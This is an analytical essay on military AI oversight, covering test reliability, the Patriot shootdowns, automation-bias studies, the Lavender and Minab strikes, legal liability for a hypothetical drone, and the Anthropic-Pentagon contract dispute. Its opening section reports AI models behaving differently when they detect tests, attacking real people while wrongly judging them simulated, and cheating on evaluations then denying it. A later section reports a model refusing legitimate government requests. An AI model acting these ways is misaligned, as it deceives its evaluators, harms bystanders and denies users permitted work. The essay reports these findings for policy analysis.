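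A model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect what it does. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. The size of the effect in the newest models is unclear. Anthropic's own audit linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but, as cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company barely estimated how the model would have behaved without that awareness.

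Trials without failures are weaker evidence of reliability if the model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a general model completes 3,000 trials without a failure but detects the test in 80% of them. Only the other 600 show how it behaves when it does not detect a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate under those conditions rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. Even that bound is optimistic if the 600 trials were unusual in some other way.

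Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a simulated one. During a British security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A targeting system that mistook a real village for an exercise would be far more dangerous than one that behaved too well in trials.

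General models may also cheat to score well on tests. The institute put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked, the models admitted to cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. The institute said such behaviour could be especially dangerous in areas such as military decision-making. More capable models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones, which suggests that better training could reduce the problem.

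None of these experiments involved weapons, and a general model that summarises reports for an officer who then reads the originals may do little harm. But the institute concluded that developers cannot yet guarantee how these systems will behave, which is a strong reason not to let the systems control a warhead. If a developer responds to questions about a general model by citing a high test score, legislators should ask how often the model showed signs of recognising a test and how it behaved when it showed none.

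### What the public can see

Most of the eight questions have a part that a ministry could publish without helping an enemy.

| Subject | The public | Cleared reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Types of target; longest flight and largest area | Features that the software uses to recognise a target |
| Mistakes | Highest permitted error rate; number and variety of trials | Results for each vehicle, sensor and kind of weather |
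| Lost link | Whether the weapon may go on to attack | Frequencies, and the jamming it can resist |
| Stopping it | The responsible post; whether recall is possible | Exact response times and codes |
| Updates | Which changes require new tests and legal review | What each update changed |
| Deception | Whether an independent team attacked the system | Which tricks worked |
| Records | What the weapon records and how long the ministry keeps it | The logs, until investigators can release them |
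| Orders | How many people must approve an attack | How the weapon verifies an order |

The highest permitted error rate would be the most controversial item to publish, because any figure above zero would be an official admission that the weapon will kill some of the wrong people, though an enemy could do little with the figure.

Britain has published the first part of JSP 936, which sets out what teams must do. The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not currently public, according to the AI Knowledge Tree, a resource for British defence researchers. Outsiders therefore cannot check how teams score a project. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, predicts that armed forces will prefer voluntary measures that give operators a general understanding of a system but do not fully address accountability.

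Some questions about control have no answer, even in classified files. Nobody can give Lapwing's error rate against a trick that the enemy has not yet invented, or promise that a general model will behave in war as it did in trials. According to the British rules, it can also be difficult or impossible to explain a particular decision by a machine-learning system in human terms. A developer who admits this gives a better answer than one who offers a reassuring percentage. A government can then set limits that work even if the software is wrong, such as a small area, a short flight and a warhead that locks itself.

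## How human supervision fails and who answers for the harm

### The Patriot shootdowns

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot is an air defence system that detects and classifies threats by computer. The battery's radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery's operators. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They had about a minute to decide, and fired after getting no reply.

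The screen was wrong for reasons the battery's crew could not see, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, not just the few Iraq might have, and a Tornado descending to land matched those criteria. The plane's transponder had a fault that the pilots did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second kind of query, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew saw little of what else was in the sky. The computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed if the battery's crew had waited, but the Army had taught them to fire early and trust the system.

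Commanders then tried to add a human check. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, writes that batteries put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a missile launched, but left the rest of the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at the command centre ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. In automatic mode, however, a ready launcher fires without a further order. The interceptor launched at the false track hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

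Central Command, which ran the war, gave a somewhat different account. According to its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre ordered two launches. Operators at two batteries and the centre had all mistaken the plane for a missile, and each report made the other operators more confident. Their agreement was weak evidence of a missile if the same interference had misled them all.

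Patriot units fought 11 engagements in that war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. As with Lapwing's false alerts, the error rate was very low, at two in 41,000 flights, but the mistakes made up 18% of the engagements because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles.

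Nobody was punished in either case. Investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the second case, but Central Command decided against discipline. Hawley thought a reprimand would have been unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

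He was probably right about the crews, but the inquiries did not pursue the people who had made the crews' mistakes likely. Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified aircraft, and Hawley found that training never included this information. He had warned about such problems in a 1992 paper. The British board listed eight groups of contributory factors, which was useful for preventing another accident but did not hold any particular person accountable for this one.

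### When people follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it or despite conflicting evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Supervision can fail in either way, and experiments have produced conflicting results about which is more common.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and judge whether it was friendly. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. After advice from the AI, people who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for those with a middling background and 16% for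 those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

These figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much AI sways people rather than how often it misleads them.

A follow-up study comes closer to answering the second question. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the first study. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could verify the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. But these percentages include many trials in which the AI was right. For the trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimated rates of about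 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than bias. That figure is probably too high. The calculation uses about as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant who was already right. Participants who kept their correct answer in those rounds would be counted as rejecting the advice.

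People deferred much more when they had no way to check. In the first of two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people watched a rapid series of images marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which it was. A robot gave an opinion that, unknown to them, was random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. The researchers did not intend the task to resemble real targeting, and participants might have reversed their answers less often if they could still see the marked image.

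By contrast, the most realistic study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found strong algorithm aversion among 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real military targeting system's interface. The aversion was especially strong when an attack would do a lot of collateral damage, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). A review of civilian research, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), is consistent with this result. It found much weaker automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when online workers judged matters they knew little about.

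These studies indicate that people don't always rubber-stamp what a computer recommends, but they are weak evidence about wartime, because no participant had a commander demanding more targets by morning. Reliable software can also make supervision worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A Lapwing operator who has watched 500 correct attacks may be less alert to the tractor than one who has watched five.

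The aircraft experiments also leave out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. This kind of error may have occurred in Iran.

### Lavender and Minab

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's army had used software called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Citing six unnamed intelligence officers, he wrote that people often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that roughly 10% of the names were wrong. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats such approvals as an example of a person who is present but doesn't really oversee anything. If Abraham's figures are right, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and checking that targets were men could have caught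 only the errors that involved women.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that decisions took seconds were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they suggest that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence human commanders required before an attack.

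That explanation shifts responsibility up the chain of command but doesn't remove it. A commander who accepts weak evidence that someone is a fighter has decided how many civilians may die by mistake, whatever the software does. The army could settle much of the dispute by releasing records of how long officers spent on each file and how many they rejected.

An American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The attack killed at least 168 people, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A later UN mission counted 157 deaths. The school's land had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall had separated the two for about a decade.

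The military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. The system combines intelligence from many sources and ranks targets, partly with Anthropic's AI model Claude. In March, former officials blamed people, not AI, because people had failed to update the data that went into Maven.

Officials gave Bloomberg accounts of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry into the Minab school strike. An analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that some staff had also relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying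 data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

If these accounts are accurate, human error put the school on the target list and automation bias helped keep it there. Officials also told Bloomberg that President Trump's order for an overwhelming assault left less time to check targets, and that the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, so they may have spent longer than that on each target, but political leaders still chose this pace, which software made possible.

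| | Lavender | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Officially acknowledged | The army had a database for cross-referencing intelligence on suspected militants | American forces probably carried out the strike; they used AI in the campaign to process information |
| Reported from unnamed sources | Approvals took about 20 seconds; about 10% of names were wrong | Maven recommended the school as a target; staff expected it to flag old data |
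| Not publicly known | How long officers usually spent, and how many people died because of wrong names | Who approved the target, what they checked, and whether they would have chosen it without Maven |

The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, and AI's role was unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). No public evidence shows that software decided on its own to attack the school. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. He may well be right, but the families would still not know whether that person had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

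### Collisions off California

A failed trial can reveal this sort of problem before anyone dies, if people hear about it. In August 2025 Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat hit the first, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. In another test some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. The captain was rescued.

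A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from other suppliers. This is a common weakness in projects that buy the vehicle from one company and the software from another, because each part can pass its own tests and still fail when the two are combined. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

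The Navy and the boatbuilders, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. The public knew about the collision only because somebody gave Reuters the videos. In November The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen BlackSea boats running Anduril software had stopped moving during another Navy trial that May. Anduril replied that such problems were typical of weapons development.

Anduril has a point, since a trial programme without failures is probably too easy. These boats were not choosing targets, so the accidents are evidence about basic control, not about mistaken attacks. But developers can defend failure as a normal part of testing only if they report what failed and what they changed. The Patriot's testers had found its main fault years before the invasion, and three airmen died because that knowledge stayed with the testers. The Senate committee's proposed incident repository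 would at least put such reports in one place.

### One dead farmer and four possible defendants

Imagine that the US Army has fielded Lapwing. A major orders a sergeant to launch it over farmland abroad, where intelligence suggests tanks are hidden. Enemy jamming cuts the radio link after ten minutes. Lapwing then mistakes a tractor for a tank and kills the farmer driving it. His family wants someone to answer for his death.

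They might start with the sergeant, who launched the drone. But an honest mistake about a target is not normally a war crime, which requires intent or, in some courts, recklessness. The sergeant believed that Lapwing would attack tanks and could not recall it after the link failed. The case would be much stronger if the sergeant had seen the tractor on video while the link still worked and let the attack continue, or had deliberately drawn the drone's boundary around a village.

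The difficulty of holding people responsible for mistaken attacks predates autonomous weapons. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and destroyed it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, because investigators concluded that nobody had known it was a hospital.

The major could be guilty in two ways. One is through her own order, if she knew that Lapwing could not tell tractors from tanks and launched it over busy fields anyway. The other is command responsibility, which makes commanders answer for crimes by the people under them. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must show that:

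- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, as a result of her failure to control them properly;
- she knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known;
- she failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it, stop it or report it for investigation.

The case here fails on the first condition. Lapwing is a weapon, not a subordinate, and cannot commit a crime. If the sergeant committed none either, there is no crime for which the major can be held responsible. The doctrine is hard to apply even with human troops. In 2016 the court convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba over crimes his militia committed in a neighbouring country. Its appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what a distant commander could do.

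The United States does not belong to the court, so an American major would in practice face her own military's justice system, which can punish neglect of duty without proof of a war crime. Each accident would also weaken her defense. After the first farmer's death, she might say she had no reason to expect it. If she sent another Lapwing over the same fields the next day, she could no longer say that.

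In principle, the state is easier to hold responsible. Nayak, Malik and colleagues point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) that international law treats the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, as the state's own, whether a person or a machine performed the act. The family would still have to show that the attack broke a rule, for example because the army had not taken feasible precautions to protect civilians. But they would not have to find a guilty individual, which avoids the responsibility gap.

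Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty clause for autonomous cyber weapons that would excuse a state if its weapon had scored well for human control and caused the harm by acting outside its programmed limits. This exception looks like a mistake. States already answer for soldiers who exceed their orders, and a government should not escape responsibility when its weapon does something nobody programmed it to do.

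The larger problem for the family is finding a court. International courts generally need a state's consent, and American law bars most claims against the government over combat or over injuries suffered abroad. That leaves diplomacy and voluntary payments. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million to settle a case Iran brought at the International Court of Justice, without accepting legal liability.

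The last candidate is Lapwing's manufacturer. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned behind an escape hatch that would not open under water, and his family sued the helicopter's manufacturer in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

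Lapwing's maker might fail that test. The army may have specified how often the drone should detect tanks without approving the company's training data or the model built from it. A court could decide that a performance target is not a precise design. The defence would also fail if the company had seen Lapwing attack tractors in its own trials and had not told the army.

Even so, the farmer's family would probably lose. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and the makers of the Vincennes's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court threw out both sets of claims, reasoning that Congress had not meant anyone to owe a duty of care to people harmed in combat. The government has better options than the family. It could sue the company for fraud and recover three times its losses if the company hid bad test results to win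 the contract, but it would not have to give the family any of that money.

### What records would change

The outcome of each claim depends on facts that the army or the company holds.

| Defendant | The claim is strong if | The claim is weak if | Records that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant | The sergeant saw the tractor and could have stopped the attack | The link had already failed | Video shown to the operator, commands sent, time the link failed |
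| Major | She knew about the tractor problem and launched over busy fields | Nobody had told her | Warnings and incident reports she received, her order, intelligence on civilian traffic |
| United States | The army skipped feasible precautions | It took them and the error was still unforeseeable | Test results, approval documents, checks made before launch |
| Manufacturer | It hid the problem or delivered a drone that failed the specification | It followed a precise design and disclosed the danger | Contract, trial data, software version, messages to the army |

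A log that records only the launch would make the sergeant look solely responsible for the harm. A fair record would also show what the sergeant saw, how much time the sergeant had to look, and what other people already knew. Investigators could then trace who knew about the tractor problem, from the trial range to the launch site, and find the person who failed to pass the information on.

Perfect logs would make it harder for each defendant to blame the others, and they might show that the army should withdraw the drone. But an honest mistake would still not be a war crime, and the farmer's family would still have no court to hear their case.

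### Who investigates

The Tornado's crew had a government that could demand answers, and British investigators got the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from American witnesses. The family of the F/A-18's pilot still waited more than 20 months for a summary. A village in a war zone usually has none of these advantages and depends on the military that attacked it for an account of what happened.

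The Pentagon created a plan in 2022 to reduce and investigate civilian harm, and federal law requires it to run a centre for this work. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that staff had left the programme or been reassigned, funding for a civilian harm database had ended, and the senior committee in charge had stopped meeting. The military was losing its means of counting mistakes while adopting software that could help it attack more targets.

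In September, witnesses discussed these problems before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group in the House of Representatives that holds hearings but cannot pass laws. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She argued that the person who presses it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer, warned that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a complex system made a particular recommendation.

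The Pentagon already has to report to Congress every year on civilian casualties, and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed requiring it to state whether AI played a part in each incident. This would take little extra work, but a yes or no would not reveal much. At Minab, for example, it may be that Maven processed the target, people supplied the wrong data and nobody checked it. A more useful report would state what the software recommended, what information it used and what the reviewer did with the recommendation.

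### Whether supervised machines would err less

Defenders of military AI can reply that people make terrible mistakes without it. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system aboard the Vincennes had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If they had trusted the system more, 290 lives might have been saved. Software does not get tired or frightened, and it could compare every target with recent satellite pictures, which few human teams have time to do. After Minab, Palantir reportedly built tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed.

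People also notice things that software may not. The September hearing opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader in Kirkuk in 2004, who came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A program that recognised the machine gun would have wrongly judged the men to be a threat.

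Anecdotes can support either side, and ethicists remain divided over whether such tools would reduce civilian deaths, as the Australian Army Research Centre notes. The claim that supervised machines make fewer errors can be tested, but the test has to compare people alone, software alone, and people with software on the same scenes. It should include traps, such as a school that an old database lists as a barracks, because ordinary scenes will not show whether reviewers catch what the software misses. The reviewers should be serving soldiers working under the time pressure they would face in war.

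Exercises cannot settle the matter without data from real attacks. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the hearing that the Pentagon should review its operations to find out whether AI-assisted systems identified targets correctly and whether their errors killed civilians. A fair comparison would also require the same information about attacks planned without AI, sorted by type of target. Otherwise, software used mostly to target runways would look safer than human planners who dealt mostly with houses.

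A lower error rate would also not guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose human planners choose 250 targets in a day and get 4% wrong, which leads to 10 mistaken attacks. With software, they choose 1,000 and get only 2% wrong, which leads to 20. Whether the extra attacks are worth it depends on what they achieve, but anyone who claims that AI makes war safer for civilians should give both the error rate and the number of mistaken attacks.

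The military could collect some of this evidence during ordinary work, using the design of the aircraft experiments. A targeting officer would record a first judgment before seeing the software's recommendation, and then confirm or change it. Later checks over thousands of targets would show how often the software corrected people and how often it misled them. The extra step would take time, so commanders might use it on a random sample of targets when the pace is high. After an accident, the record would also help investigators by showing what the officer thought before seeing the recommendation.

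## When companies set their own limits on military use

A company can limit what an army does with its product before anyone is harmed. It can forbid certain uses in the contract, train an AI model to refuse them, or stop supplying the army. No legislature sets these limits, and most weaken once the army has the product.

### Contracts, refusals and withdrawal

Suppose a company sells the US Army a general AI model on condition that the model never chooses targets for Lapwing. If officers break the condition, the company can cancel the contract or sue, but only if it finds out. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked its model Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon.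 A company in that position has to rely on the customer to be honest or on a whistleblower to report a breach.

A refusal trained into the model works even if nobody reports a breach. But the model has little information beyond the request, so it might refuse to pick a target for a drone and still agree to label every vehicle in a photograph, and other software could then send the labels to the drone. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency. Anthropic helped to fix the problem, but the government later cited the refusals in court against the company.

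A company that withdraws can stop supplying new versions, but it may be unable to take back old ones. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a Claude model that the Pentagon had already installed. A company has much more control over a service it runs itself. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a request to activate his Starlink satellite internet near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian warships with drone boats.

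Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that suppliers can shape military decisions without bad intent. They want armies to be able to replace one company's model with another's, and they want limits on military use to be built into software that the state controls. Their proposal is sensible but untested, and the ministry controlling that software may be the same one that wants the limits removed.

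### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to find objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, which ran out in 2019. It also published principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

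The protest had more effect on Google than on Maven, which other companies continued. Palantir now sells the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that American forces used in Iran. Poland agreed in November 2026 to buy it for about $300 million over five years, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about Palantir. Poland's defence minister said his country would hold "all the keys" because the servers and data would stay with its armed forces, but the newsletter pointed out that this does not settle who updates the software.

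Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments with national security. The public had no vote on whether Google made or dropped the pledge.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was willing to work for the military. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while similar limits were in force.

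In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic had different reasons for each limit. On weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given the harm a mistake could do. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company said using today's models in fully autonomous weapons would endanger American troops as well as civilians. This is a claim about a product. Its developer is well placed to make it, and better test results could overturn it. For now, it is supported by the evidence that general models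 can recognise tests and mistake real targets for simulated ones.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Testing cannot determine whether surveillance violates rights, and a company has no special authority to decide the question, though it can decline to take part.

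The limits were narrower than the publicity might suggest. They allowed the military to use Claude within Maven to help rank targets in Iran, because people still decided whether to attack. They would therefore not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab.

### How the talks failed

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. The Coons-Reed bill would put the holder of that post in charge of approving autonomous weapons.

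In his best argument, he told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. If so, a commander under attack might have had to wait for the company's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its two limits.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

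On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label usually associated with foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

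Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

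### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
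| Ruling | Lin, 27 August 2026: for Anthropic | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026: for the Pentagon, 2-1 |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation still in force |

Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic might have a back door into Claude, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It now argued only that it could not trust Anthropic, largely because the company had criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She blocked Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

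Part of her ruling bears on democratic oversight. To let Congress check the secretary's decision, Section 3252 requires him to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that contained none of this information.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. Under that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if it has what Katsas called "noble intentions". Claude had refused government users' requests more than once, according to Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

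Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the preceding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, that reading might make a software company a risk because it can cut off a customer for not paying, or because it sends out updates. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other, and presumably chose the different words deliberately.

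The wording explains why the courts disagreed about what a supply chain risk is, but not why they disagreed about free speech. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. They were reviewing separate designations, but both arose from the same dispute in the same week, so the judges do disagree about Hegseth's motive.

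Katsas also worried that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic could not switch off an installed model during a battle, but it could train the next version to refuse more. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version, which should catch many new refusals, though perhaps not all.

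Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Katsas called Claude "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it a "fundamental black box". They meant this as a reason to let the Pentagon remove Claude, but it equally supports Anthropic's argument that Claude should not choose whom to kill.

The ruling could also discourage useful safeguards. Under the majority's reading, a company that trained its model to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson and colleagues propose, would be manipulating its product. The company would be safer adding the refusal only if the government asked for it, but a leader planning a coup would not ask. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court in October that companies cannot promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation,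 according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

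Military contractors still cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and complained that its terms ruled out weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). RedState, which supported neither of Anthropic's refusals, reported that the company did allow weapons development.

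Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before, at a price that valued the company at almost $2 trillion. It could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, although it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. A start-up that sells mainly to the military probably could not, so most companies will have less freedom to refuse than Anthropic did.

### What other companies accepted

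OpenAI's published limits look much like Anthropic's. Its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems or high-stakes automated decisions, according to a July 2026 company statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The contract wording that OpenAI released in February allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes. It barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. US policy does not require a person to approve each attack, so that clause may forbid very little, and the Pentagon can rewrite the policy. OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud. This may be the more effective limit, because a drone that has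 lost its radio link cannot use a model in a distant data centre.

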